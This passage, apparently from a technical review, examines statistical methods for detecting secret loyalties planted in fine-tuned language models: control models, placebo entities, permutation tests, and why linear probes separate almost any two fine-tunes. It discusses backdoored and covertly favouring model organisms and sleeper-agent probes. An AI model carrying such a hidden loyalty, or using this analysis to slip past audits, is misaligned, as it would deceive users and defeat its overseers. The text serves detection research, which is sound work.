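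D can also remove evidence of a loyalty. If the loyalty leaves a trace whatever the prompt is about, as the fine-tuning topics did in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the trace is also present on the placebo prompts and cancels. A value of D near zero therefore means only that the change does not depend on which entity the prompt names, and the model could still have a loyalty.

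### Subtracting before measuring length

The base model cancels out because the formula subtracts vectors. Studies of fine-tuning often start with a distance instead. For example, *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures drift as the distance between the average activations of the fine-tuned and base models on the same prompts. This is a sensible measure of how far training has moved a model, but such distances can't replace the vectors in D.

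In a two-dimensional example, training moves the supplier's representation by (3, 4) in the suspect and by (3, −4) in the control. Both shifts have length 5, so the difference in length is zero, although the two fine-tuned representations are 8 units apart. If the base representation had started 4 units lower on the second axis and the fine-tuned ones had ended up in the same places, the shifts would have been (3, 8) and (3, 0), and their lengths would have differed by about 5.5. The difference in length therefore depends on where the base model started, which has no bearing on how the suspect and the control differ.

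Subtracting the placebos' average gap between suspect and control from the target's gap, as vectors, removes the drift they share. The length of the resulting vector, D, measures the target's own shift. Subtracting the average length of the placebos' gaps from the length of the target's gap can misstate that shift. Suppose the shared drift is 10 units and the target's own shift is 1 unit. If the shift is at right angles to the drift, the target's gap is √101, or about 10.05, units long and the placebos' gaps are 10 units long, so subtracting lengths gives about 0.05, a twentieth of the true shift. If the shift points against the drift, the result is −1. Subtracting the vectors first gives a length of 1 in both cases. Noise still biases the squared length of D upwards, so it needs the same split-half correction as any other mean difference.

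### A worked example

A researcher with a specific hypothesis can reduce each vector to a single number by projecting it onto a fixed unit vector w. For the retailer's model, w might point from the base model's average activation on sentences that criticise a company to its average on sentences that praise one. Projection is linear, so everything that cancelled in the vectors also cancels in the projections. The researcher must choose w before looking at D, because projecting D onto its own direction gives D's length, which is positive even when D is pure noise.

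The invented figures below are projections of the shift from the base model, in arbitrary units. Shifts make the table easier to read, but raw projections would give the same 0.30 in the bottom right corner.

| | Ink supplier | Rivals (average) | Supplier minus rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Control | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Suspect minus control | 0.40 | 0.10 | **0.30** |

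Comparing the suspect with the base model would give a shift of 0.90 towards praise, three times the part that is specific to the supplier and to the suspect's training. More than half of the 0.90 also appears in the control, which never learned to recommend anyone. The control's 0.05 means that the supplier moved slightly more than its rivals even without the recommendations, perhaps because customers mention it more often.

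### Ranking the target against the placebos

Whether 0.30 is a lot depends on how much companies differ anyway, since some will have moved further than others for no interesting reason. To find out, the researcher treats each placebo in turn as though it were the target, computes its difference-in-differences against the other entities, and looks at where the real target ranks. With K placebos, the p-value is

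p = (1 + number of placebos that score at least as high as the target) / (K + 1)

This is a permutation test, because it reassigns the label "target" among the entities. If the supplier ranks first among 20 entities, itself and 19 rivals serving as placebos, p is 1/20, or 0.05, the smallest value possible with 19 placebos. A difference of 3.0 instead of 0.30 would give the same p, because the test uses only the rank. Reaching 0.01 requires 99 placebos. An auditor who checks fifty possible principals and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm would normally divide the threshold by fifty, to 0.001, which requires 999 placebos. There are enough companies and politicians for that, but perhaps not enough countries.

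The test assumes that, without favouritism, the target is equally likely to take any rank. A famous firm ranked among 19 obscure ones violates this assumption, so the placebos have to match the target in how much the model has learned about them. The model also must not favour any of the placebos. One of Lamerton and Roger's models, the less selective 7B variant, also favoured politicians who resembled its principal. If one of these politicians is among the 19 placebos and scores higher than the target, p rises to 0.10.

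Testing twenty entities also doesn't make up for having only one suspect model and one control. Every score in the ranking comes from the same two training runs, so if a quirk of one run shifted the supplier's representation, the supplier would rank first. Only further training runs can rule this out.

### What each control removes

The control described so far is a model fine-tuned on the same chats without the recommendations. Researchers also use several other controls, some because they take fewer resources and some because they answer a different question.

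| Control model | What the comparison removes | What remains besides the favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | What the model knew before fine-tuning | All drift |
| Fine-tune on unrelated data | Also the effects common to most fine-tuning | The topic, the style and any new knowledge of the entity |
| Same prompts, neutral answers | Also the topic and the exposure to the prompts | Anything else that differs between the two sets of answers |
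| Same recipe, favouring another entity | Also the general effects of learning to favour someone | What each model learned about its own principal |
| Same recipe and entity, another random seed | The favouritism itself, if both runs learned it | Chance differences between training runs |

A control trained on the same prompts with neutral answers can rule out findings that looked convincing in a comparison with the base model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that gives the model a negative view of a particular person. For each backdoor they trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, with normal answers. One of their methods looks for the trigger in the weights. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly its representation points in the directions that fine-tuning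 taught the model to respond to. For some backdoors the trigger ranked first or second, but it ranked just as high in the control, where it triggers nothing. The method finds what a model learned to recognise in its input, and both models were trained on prompts containing the trigger. Refusal words that came up for a backdoor trained with LoRA also looked like a detection but failed the same check. An ink supplier whose name appears in a year of chats would presumably stand out in both of the retailer's models too.

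Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of how much this choice of control matters for behaviour. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers, and trained the control on correct answers to the same questions. The original model refused 87.1% of a set of 35 harmful requests, the control 78.6% and the harmful fine-tune 62.3%. Refusals fell by 24.8 points after training on harmful answers, but they also fell by 8.5 points after training on correct ones. The 8.5-point drop is within the noise for so few requests, though earlier work also found that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals.

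If the loyal answers are longer and warmer than the neutral ones, the comparison also measures differences in length and warmth. To compare risky financial advice with prudent advice, Kaplan had another model write prudent answers that matched the risky ones in length and tone. When testing for loyalty, the neutral answers should also mention the entity about as often as the loyal ones do. Content-matched controls, such as the one in *LoyalLens*, are based on this idea.

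Training a second model with the same recipe to favour a different entity goes further. Call the models' principals A and B. Both models have learned to favour somebody, so any general effect of doing so, such as a readier tone of endorsement, cancels. Each principal can also serve as the other's placebo. If favouring moves the principal's representation by τ in both cases, then

[h_A(A) − h_B(A)] − [h_A(B) − h_B(B)] = τ − (−τ) = 2τ

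where h_A is the model loyal to A. The effect counts twice, which makes it easier to see above the noise. The same arithmetic is a warning for anyone using a longer list of placebos. B has moved in the control, so including it among the ordinary placebos distorts their average.

A second run with the same data and a different random seed shows how large a difference chance can produce. If both runs learned the loyalty, D between them should be close to zero. Kaplan used such pairs as the noise floor for his readings of the models' activations. He also gave each of 40 model configurations the same test questions twice and compared the two sets of answers. For the main set of questions, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as chance would predict. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) applies a similar null test to a crosscoder built to be sensitive to small differences, and reports that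 the crosscoder produced no spurious findings where no fine-tuning difference existed. A researcher can test D in the same way by comparing two neutral controls trained with different seeds. If the ink supplier stands out there as well, something is wrong with the prompts or the placebos.

### How large drift can be

Drift is often large, and harmless training can produce a lot of it. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked it in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each original model, they defined seven directions, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction runs from the average activation under instructions that contradict the trait to the average under instructions that embody it. Every ten training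 steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the last-token activations across prompts and projected the result onto each direction. They measured drift as the change in each of the seven projections since the start of training.

Across 48 training runs on four datasets, most of the movement was along one line, a single combination of the seven numbers that accounted for 78.6% of the variance. Movement along this line corresponds mainly to less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, training on school mathematics moved the model in almost the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, but less far. Distance alone did not reliably indicate how dangerous a model was. Two Llama runs moved equally far, but one model gave misaligned answers to 4.0% of the test questions and the other to 29.2%.

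Nghiem and colleagues then trained regression models to predict the misalignment rate from all seven numbers. They tested them on 468 checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from three datasets not used for calibration. The best version missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. The miss rate was 24.0% for a version that used only the length of the average shift, 47.0% for one that used only the training loss, and 43.9% for one that used seven random directions. A low-dimensional summary is therefore useful only if its directions suit the question.

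One matched comparison used a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports and harmless answers that GPT-4o wrote to the same prompts. Training on the dangerous answers produced misalignment rates between 7.4% and 26.4%, while training on the harmless ones produced at most 0.46%. Yet the harmless training caused 72% as much drift from the base model as the dangerous training in Llama, and 65% as much in Qwen 2.5 7B.

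This kind of monitoring measures broad drift, which D subtracts, so it would probably miss a change aimed at one entity. If one of the 115 prompts named the ink supplier and its activation moved by a full unit, the average would move by less than 0.01. Nghiem and colleagues leave deliberately hidden backdoors to future work. Their results are still useful for choosing a control, because drift depends on the training method as well as the data. Drift built up over roughly 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within 10 with full fine-tuning. A LoRA-trained control is therefore a poor match for a suspect model whose developer retrained all the weights.

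Kaplan used the same seven directions on his medical models and found drift that did not show in their answers. The internal readings moved steadily as the share of harmful training answers rose. But when Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, its answers to questions about seeking resources and influence stayed indistinguishable from the control's until that share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the proportion of the same model's answers that counted as aligned was 30 points lower at a share of 75%.

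### When the target and the placebos drift differently

Difference-in-differences depends on the assumption that, if the suspect had learned no favouritism, the gap between suspect and control would have been the same for the target as for the average placebo. Nobody can observe this counterfactual. The target may drift more than the placebos, provided that it does so by the same amount in both models. In the worked example, the supplier moved 0.05 further than its rivals in the control, and the assumption is that drift would have produced the same difference in the suspect. Drift may instead be proportional. The supplier moved 11% further than its rivals in the control, and adding 11% to the rivals' 0.55 in the suspect gives 0.61, which leaves an excess of 0.29. The two versions agree closely here, but they would diverge if the control had shown a large gap between the supplier and its rivals.

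The way a prompt is constructed can make the assumption false. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on answers that were appropriate in context, such as advice to select farm animals by sex, then asked similarly constructed questions about people at work. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% after. Training on data handling and physical risk had similar but mostly smaller effects on questions about users' privacy and human safety, respectively.

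To explain this, Bakman and colleagues compared activations at the last token of each question before and after training. Training questions and test questions were close together in the original model, and training shifted them in similar directions. Both similarities were much higher than those between the training questions and questions from two unrelated collections, Dolly and XSTest. The researchers suggest that the shifts were similar because the original activations were similar. If a layer computes hW from its input h, changing the weights by ΔW changes the output by hΔW, so similar inputs get similar shifts. To test this explanation, they subtracted a multiple of the test questions' average activation from the training questions' activations during training. This made the two sets of activations less alike, and misalignment fell substantially in most settings.

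The same argument shows why the target and the placebos need identical prompt templates. Suppose that the activation on a prompt is roughly a template part x_t plus an entity part x_e. Training shifts it by

(x_t + x_e)ΔW

If every entity appears in the same template, the template's part of the shift cancels between target and placebos, leaving (x_e − x_p)ΔW. If the researcher instead asks "Which ink should I buy from this supplier?" about the target and "When was this company founded?" about the placebos, a further term (x_t − x_t′)ΔW remains. Only the first question resembles the customer-service chats, so the target would seem to have moved further even if the model treated all the companies alike. The control removes this extra term only if its training changed the weights in the same way, which the researcher can't assume. Changing the questions' vocabulary wouldn't solve the problem.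 When Bakman and colleagues had another model reword their privacy questions as thoroughly as possible, misalignment fell but stayed well above its original level. The safest procedure is to write the templates once and insert each name in turn, preferably using names that split into the same number of tokens.

Even with identical templates, some entities drift more than others because they resemble what the model is learning about. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen 2.5 which countries 10,000 invented places were in, and measured how much its activations for real places outside the training data drifted. The invented names were either realistic, like "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), or random identifiers. Drift is one minus the cosine similarity between the activations at the last token of a real place's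 name before and after training. It rose to about 5% in the first pass through the data with both kinds of name, as the model picked up the question format. It then stayed there with random identifiers but rose to about 11% with realistic names.

Their simplified account treats the model's knowledge as a matrix that maps an internal representation of each subject, its key k, to an answer. Learning a new fact about subject j changes the model's answer for another subject h in proportion to the overlap of their keys, k_j·k_h. Most of the companies named in the retailer's chats are office suppliers, so other office suppliers would drift more than banks or airlines. With banks as placebos and an unrelated fine-tune as the control, the ink supplier would stand out even if nobody had favoured it. A control trained on the same chats would show much the same gap between the ink supplier and the banks,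 so most of the error would cancel.

Choosing placebos that closely resemble the target also has a drawback. If training moves the target by τ, then under the same account a placebo with overlap ρ moves by ρτ, and D recovers only (1 − ρ)τ. With an overlap of 0.7, D would miss 70% of the effect. The actual loss is hard to predict because the raw cosine between two names' activations is higher than the overlap that matters. In the original model, the random identifiers already had an average cosine of 0.45 with real cities, yet learning about them barely affected what the model knew about those cities. A researcher could use one set of close rivals and one of more distant companies as placebos. If D is much larger with the distant set, either the favouritism has spread to the rivals or all office suppliers have drifted together. The gap between the two sets in the control helps to distinguish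 these explanations.

### A published measure for social groups

Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, come closest to this design. They measured whether fine-tuning had moved a social group, such as immigrants or old people, towards pleasant or unpleasant associations. For each group they used 50 neutral sentences from fixed templates, of the form "[group] go to the park", along with 100 positive and 100 negative sentences that served all the groups. They converted every sentence to a relative representation with 1,000 anchor sentences, using final-layer activations averaged over tokens. A group's score B is its average distance from the negative sentences minus its average distance from the positive ones, so a higher score means more pleasant associations. The shift is

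ΔB = B(fine-tuned model) − B(base model)

B uses only distances between sentences in the same model. The base model contributes only a number that the formula subtracts. If a researcher took the difference between ΔB for a suspect and ΔB for a control, the base model would cancel out, as it does in D.

Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on harmless examples from WildGuardMix, a collection for training safety filters, and separately on an even mix of harmful and synthetic examples. They averaged the weights of the two resulting versions in five proportions, which gave seven versions of each model in total, ranging from safe to harmful. They compared ΔB with the change in each model's output on three benchmarks: harmful responses on WildGuardMix, agreement with stereotypes on DecodingTrust, and toxic statements about particular groups on ToxiGen. The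 table gives the correlation under full fine-tuning, then under LoRA. The correlation should be negative, because ΔB falls as associations become less pleasant.

| Benchmark | Mistral | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | −0.67 / −0.61 | −0.68 / −0.65 | −0.37 / −0.04 |
| DecodingTrust | −0.82 / −0.77 | −0.84 / −0.75 | −0.34 / −0.14 |
| ToxiGen | −0.19 / −0.43 | −0.62 / −0.50 | −0.31 / −0.25 |

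Fifteen of the 18 correlations are statistically significant. Each one pools the seven versions of a model with all the groups, however, and five of the seven versions are blends of the other two, so the data points are far from independent. Pooling also leaves open what drives the correlation. If harmful training made the associations of every group less pleasant by the same amount, and made the output worse for every group, ΔB would track the benchmark well without distinguishing one group from another. A comparison on Llama suggests that general movement accounts for a good part of the result. One minus CKA, which reflects only how much the representations have changed, detected the more biased cases on WildGuardMix with an AUROC of 0.864, against 0.964 for ΔB. (The main results give 0.89 for ΔB in what appears to be the same setting.)

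Repeated training runs also show why a harmless fine-tune is a better control than the base model. Jeliński and colleagues trained Llama with three random seeds on each of the two datasets, and the standard deviation of ΔB between runs was 0.003. Relative to the base model, the average ΔB over the groups was 0.291 after harmless training and −0.051 after the harmful mix. The 0.291 is broad drift, a large move towards pleasant associations that was not aimed at any particular group. This drift hides most of the harmful mix's effect when the base model is the reference. Relative to the harmless fine-tune, the harmful mix moved the groups by −0.342, more than a hundred times the standard deviation between seeds. Three runs give only a rough estimate of that variation, but the conclusion would hold even if the variation were ten times larger.

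Jeliński and colleagues do not subtract placebo groups. They could do so without new data, because they already have a ΔB for every group and could use the average of the other groups as the baseline for each one. The calculation would work equally well for companies or politicians, because a group's label is only a phrase in the template. It would also take little compute, since an audit of one model takes about three minutes on a single graphics processor.

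The method carries over to single entities more easily than the evidence for it. Training data contains far more text about immigrants than about most ink suppliers, so a model's associations with a supplier may be weaker and vary more from sentence to sentence. The positive and negative sentences describe joy, love, shame and oppression, and a model can learn to recommend a supplier without associating it with any of these. A shift for a whole group also can't reveal which member the training targeted, and training a model to favour one politician might not move its representation of "politicians" at all. However, single entities make better placebos, since there are hundreds of comparable companies and only a couple of dozen groups in DecodingTrust. The largest gap in the evidence is that neither training set singled out one group for different treatment, so the correlations can't show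 whether ΔB would have distinguished that group from the rest.

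## Does telling a loyal model from its control show that the loyalty was found?

Unlike the study of social groups, two projects from July 2026 include models trained to favour a single entity, each with a matched control. In one project, a probe distinguished the loyal model's activations from the control's almost perfectly. Neither project has been peer reviewed. The larger problem is that a probe can also separate two models when neither is loyal to anyone, so a high score does not by itself show that the probe detected loyalty.

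### Two projects with matched controls

LoyalLens uses fictional principals, so the original model knows nothing about them. The loyal model and the control learn from the same prompts, and their training data differ only in about 120 answer tokens, which favour the principal in the loyal model's data and are neutral in the control's. 2vane then gives both models identical prompts and trains a linear probe on the residual stream to predict which model an activation came from. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.00, even on prompts that never mention the principal. The main experiments use Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the result also held on SmolLM2-1.7B, which is from another model family. A direction found for one principal did not separate loyal from control models for another, so 2vane claims only to detect loyalty to a particular principal. The detection code is public, but the code for creating the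 loyal models is available only on request.

The other set of models comes from the *Secret Loyalties Hackathon*, which Apart Research ran with Formation Research on 24–26 July 2026. In *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, xero91 released ten loyal LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each with a control trained by the same recipe without the loyalty. Each loyal model frames a narrow topic in its principal's favour when a certain condition is met. The principals are real, but xero91 discloses only their categories.

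| Principal | Activation rate | Activation selectivity | Highest black-box detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-state 1 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.6 |
| Nation-state 2 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| Nation-state 3 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.2 |
| Nation-state 4 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| Corporation 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| Corporation 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| AI company executive | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Political leader | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
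| Ideology 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| Ideology 2 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.4 |

Selectivity for the principal was 1.0 in all ten. These figures appear to rest on very few prompts, because every activation rate is a multiple of one twelfth. With 12 prompts, an observed rate of 11/12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. The activation selectivities seem to be the share of a model's loyal answers that came on prompts meeting the condition. Nation-state 1's model, for example, would have given 11 loyal answers on such prompts and 4 on others, for a selectivity of 11/15, or 0.73. If this reading is right, half of the loyal answers from the AI executive's model came when the condition was absent, so its loyalty hardly depends on the condition.

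The black-box detection rates are far above those Lamerton and Roger found, which were mostly zero. Some of these detections may be false, since leading questions readily elicit false claims of loyalty from models and xero91's model card gives no rates for the controls. xero91 built the set to test whether a probe trained on one principal works on others, and added the second corporation and the second ideology to allow comparisons within those categories. The card mentions at least 28 such pairwise probes but doesn't give their results.

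### Why a probe can separate almost any two fine-tunes

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, ran the control experiment that matters most for LoyalLens. The preprint is mainly about honesty. For each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one LoRA version on correct answers and another on plausible wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. A linear probe separated the two versions with an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers in four of the models, and 0.9997 in Pythia-1.4B.

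Zolfaghari then trained two more versions of each model on random subsets of data that had nothing to do with the honesty distinction. A probe separated the two versions just as well, with an AUROC between 0.992 and 1.000 at layer 1 and 1.0 at some layer in every model. Zolfaghari calls this difference a fine-tuning fingerprint and recommends that any study of contrasting fine-tunes include this control.

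A one-dimensional case explains the result. Suppose that the two models' activations, projected onto the probe's direction, follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that one model's values are higher by d standard deviations. The difference between a random value from each model then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An offset of 1 gives 0.76, an offset of 2 gives 0.92 and an offset of 4 gives 0.998. Nothing in the formula depends on what the offset means. It could come from a loyalty, a habit of apologising or a different order of training examples.

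A much smaller change is enough when there are many dimensions. Activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B have 1,536 coordinates. If these varied independently and fine-tuning shifted each one by a tenth of its standard deviation, the offset along a probe that combined them would be 0.1 × √1,536, or about 3.9 standard deviations. Real coordinates are correlated, which can make the task harder. It can also make it easier, because a probe can use directions in which activations hardly vary between prompts.

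This makes the probe a poor detector if a high AUROC counts as an alarm. An auditor who compared a hundred harmless customer-service models with controls trained on other companies' chats would get nearly a hundred false alarms, if Zolfaghari's controls are a guide. Shuffling the labels, a standard check, doesn't reveal the problem. In Zolfaghari's honesty experiment, shuffled labels gave a chance-level AUROC, between 0.495 and 0.500. This shows that the probe wasn't finding patterns in random labels, but it doesn't explain why the real labels are separable.

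2vane compares LoyalLens with two earlier results, and both comparisons need care. One is an AUROC of 99.3% for probes on sleeper agents, which are models with a planted backdoor. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes the probes as classifiers that predict when a model will switch to its hidden behaviour, so they distinguish two states of one model. A constant trace of the training run can separate a loyal model from its control in LoyalLens, but it cannot separate these two states, because both come from the same weights.

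2vane also compares the LoyalLens probe with Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits, which found nothing until the auditor knew the principal. The two methods had different tasks as well as different kinds of access, though 2vane presents access as the only difference. Lamerton and Roger's auditor had to name the principal, the condition and the behaviour of a model that might have been harmless. The LoyalLens probe only had to match new activations to one of two models, using labelled activations from both that were supplied by someone who already knew which model was loyal.

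### Is a difference of 120 tokens enough?

2vane anticipates the objection that an AUROC of 1.00 shows only that two fine-tunes can be told apart. It replies that the loyal model and its control differ by only about 120 answer tokens, "so nothing else can be driving it".

Zolfaghari's controls learned from different examples, so their separation may partly reflect different topics or styles. LoyalLens removes most of these differences. If its two runs also used the same random seed, example order and hardware, the whole difference between the models would come from the tokens that differ in their training data. If the seeds differed, they would cause some of it. 2vane's public description does not specify the seeds or the number of training runs.

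Even with identical seeds, the changed tokens may make the models differ in ways that have nothing to do with loyalty. The first changed token alters one update to the weights, and every later update then starts from slightly different weights, so the final models could differ in ways unrelated to the principal. The model may also learn something simpler than loyalty from the changed tokens. For example, if the favoured option often came first, it may learn to pick the first of two options.

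To test this, the researcher could make a sham pair by changing 120 answer tokens in the control's training data in a way that favours nobody, then training a second model from the same seed. If a probe also separates this model from the control with an AUROC of 1.00, the score reflects only that something changed, not what changed. The researcher could also vary the number of changed tokens. With no changes, the two models should be identical and the AUROC exactly 0.5. If changing a single irrelevant token brought the AUROC close to 1, the minimal pair would offer little protection against the fingerprint problem. If the AUROC stayed near 0.5 for the sham pairs and the probe separated only the loyal pair, 2vane's reply would be much stronger.

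The separation on unrelated prompts is also ambiguous, because an offset that has nothing to do with the principal would produce it too. Once the AUROC is 1.00 everywhere, it can't show whether the two models differ more on prompts about the principal than on prompts about placebo entities.

### What the failure to transfer could mean

2vane takes the lack of transfer between principals as evidence that each direction is specific to one principal, but each direction could equally be specific to one training run. The table gives the expected results for a probe trained on a model loyal to principal A and its control, depending on what the probe has found.

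| Tested on | A trace of one training run | Loyalty to A | Favouritism in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two models, new prompts | Separates | Separates | Separates |
| A new loyal model and control for A | Not reliably | Separates | Separates |
| A loyal model and control for B | Not reliably | Not reliably | Separates |

The LoyalLens results fill in the top and bottom rows. They count against favouritism in general, but they can't distinguish the other two columns, which have the same entries in both rows. The middle row would distinguish them, but filling it in requires training the loyalty to A again with a new seed.

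One successful transfer wouldn't show that the probe had found the loyalty either. Each new pair of models has its own offset, which has some component along the old probe's direction by chance. If that component is 4 standard deviations long, the AUROC is 0.998 when it points the same way as the probe and 0.002 when it points the opposite way. An unrelated pair can therefore look like near-perfect transfer about half the time. The chance that the components for five unrelated pairs all point the same way as the probe is 1/32.

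Zolfaghari's attempt to separate the honesty signal from the fingerprint has a related weakness. The direction separating the honest and dishonest versions had an average absolute cosine of 0.016 to 0.048 with the direction separating the two unrelated fine-tunes, which Zolfaghari takes as evidence that the signals are largely distinct. But the second direction is the fingerprint of two other training runs, and there is little reason to expect the honest and dishonest versions' own fingerprints to point the same way as that one. The cosine could have been this low even if the honesty probe had detected only a fingerprint. Removing the fingerprint direction also raised the honesty probe's log-loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 3.7% to 23.4%, so Zolfaghari does not claim a complete separation.

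A low cosine, at least between weight changes, doesn't necessarily mean that two models behave differently. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained 15 LoRA adapters with different seeds to predict brain activity. The weight changes from two seeds had a cosine of 0.026, but the resulting changes in prediction had a correlation of 0.934. A LoRA adapter's weight change is the product BA, and the matrix A starts at random and changes little in training, so different seeds can produce almost perpendicular weight changes even when the adapters do nearly the same thing.

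### Would two controls separate as well?

The most direct check on LoyalLens would be to train the control twice, with different seeds, and see whether a probe can tell the two copies apart. Zolfaghari's experiment doesn't answer this, because the two unrelated models had different data. (The preprint lists three seeds for Gemma-2-2B, but their fingerprint figures are identical to the last digit, so they probably come from a single comparison.)

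Work on generated text suggests that the copies would differ. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the random seed. A classifier identified which model had generated a single piece of text 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the data order was also the same and only the initial weights differed, accuracy was still 39.9%. Two LoRA adapters on one frozen model should differ less than models trained from scratch, but activations don't have the randomness of sampled text, and a probe can detect very small offsets.

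*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) compares the effect of the seed with that of the dataset. Rane trained 36 adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B, two seeds on each of 18 datasets, and summarised each model's activations on 200 neutral prompts in 78 numbers, mostly the length and spread of the activations at different depths. On a map of these summaries, the two seeds of every dataset lay close together. The seed therefore had a smaller effect than the dataset, but a summary this coarse can't show whether a probe on the full activations would separate the seeds. Similarly, the three training runs of Jeliński and colleagues agreed closely on a single bias score but could still be separable.

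AUROC is a poor scale for comparing these effects because it has a ceiling. Offsets of 6 and 12 standard deviations both round to 1.00. If two controls were 6 apart and the loyal model were 12 from each, the loyal training would have had a clear additional effect that AUROC would not show. Researchers should therefore report the size of the offset on held-out prompts, both between loyal models and controls and between the controls themselves.

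A model loyal to somebody else is a stricter control. *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms* (ShayanShamsi) provides models that could serve this purpose. They are based on Qwen2.5, at 3 and 7 billion parameters, and trained to covertly favour Coca-Cola over Pepsi or the reverse. The model card reports no matched controls or probe results. A probe would almost certainly distinguish the Coca-Cola model from the Pepsi model on any text, so a difference would be informative only if it depended on which brand the prompt names.

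*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar test on models trained to keep a secret word. Researchers converted the activation differences caused by fine-tuning into text, then counted how often each model's text contained its own secret word and those of the other models. For most models, the secret word appeared considerably more often in their own text. This shows that the method recovers something about the particular secret, which a high separation score alone would not show. The same comparison would suit xero91's ten organisms, but outside researchers can't write prompts about principals whose names they don't know.

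### How many models, not how many prompts

Running 1,000 prompts through one loyal model and one control gives 2,000 activations but only one comparison between training runs. The activations show how these two models differ, but not what would happen if somebody trained the models again.

Suppose the measured effect varies between pairs of training runs with a standard deviation of σ_r, and between prompts with a standard deviation of σ_p. With m pairs and n separate prompts for each, the variance of the average effect is

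σ_r²/m + σ_p²/(mn)

If σ_r = 0.2 and σ_p = 1, one pair with 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.20. Ignoring the variation between runs would give 0.03, so an accidental effect of 0.2 would look about six standard errors from zero. Five pairs with 100 prompts each reduce the true standard error to 0.10 with half as many prompts in total.

In a permutation test, the number of models limits how low the p-value can be. With three loyal and three control models, there are 20 ways to choose which three count as loyal. The lowest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/20, which occurs when the true assignment gives the largest effect of all 20. Five loyal and five control models allow 252 assignments and a minimum of 1/252. With one of each, the minimum is 1/2, however many prompts the researcher uses.

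The AUROC of a probe trained on all six models can't serve as the effect in this test, because a probe in 1,536 dimensions could separate six average activations however they were labelled. If each model has its own offset, the probe may separate all 20 assignments about equally well. The researcher needs either a measure chosen in advance, such as the projected difference-in-differences, or a probe tested on models it was not trained on. With three models of each kind, the researcher would train the probe on two loyal models and two controls, test it on the remaining loyal model and control, and repeat this for the other combinations.

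xero91's organisms offer a different kind of replication, with ten principals and one training run for each. If all ten loyal models shifted in the predicted direction relative to their controls, a test that flips the sign of each difference would give a p-value of 1/1,024. This would support a claim about the recipe across principals. It would not show whether an unusually large shift for one corporation comes from the corporation or from that run. Results for pairs of principals need similar caution. Ten organisms make 45 pairs, but each organism belongs to nine of them, so the 45 results are far from independent.

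Rane trained a classifier on activation summaries from one seed of every dataset, and it identified the dataset behind the other seed 100% of the time. Rane then removed both seeds of a dataset from the training data and tested whether the classifier could identify the dataset's domain (medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text or creative writing). Accuracy fell to 61.1%, with chance at 20%. A check with shuffled labels showed that the apparently perfect domain predictions in an early trial came from recognising datasets the classifier had already seen. A loyalty probe could likewise recognise a familiar training set without finding anything that loyal models have in common.

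The uncertainty also depended on the unit of resampling. A classifier that used only summaries of the weights reached 41.7%. When Rane resampled individual predictions, the 95% interval was 25.0–58.3%, above chance. But two seeds of one dataset are not independent, and resampling whole datasets widened the interval to 19.4–63.9%, which includes chance. The result for activations stayed above chance with either method.

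Training more models need not be expensive. Rane did the whole study on a cloud budget of 30 dollars. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) uses 100 adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each trained on its own 500 examples and about a megabyte in size. The adapters fall into two classes, according to whether their training included politics, which the paper treats as a sensitive domain. The paper uses two sets of 100 questions, one about politics and government and one from general trivia with all the training topics filtered out. A loyalty study could copy this design, with loyal and control adapters as the classes and prompts about the principal in place of the political questions.

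### Held-out prompts and word counts

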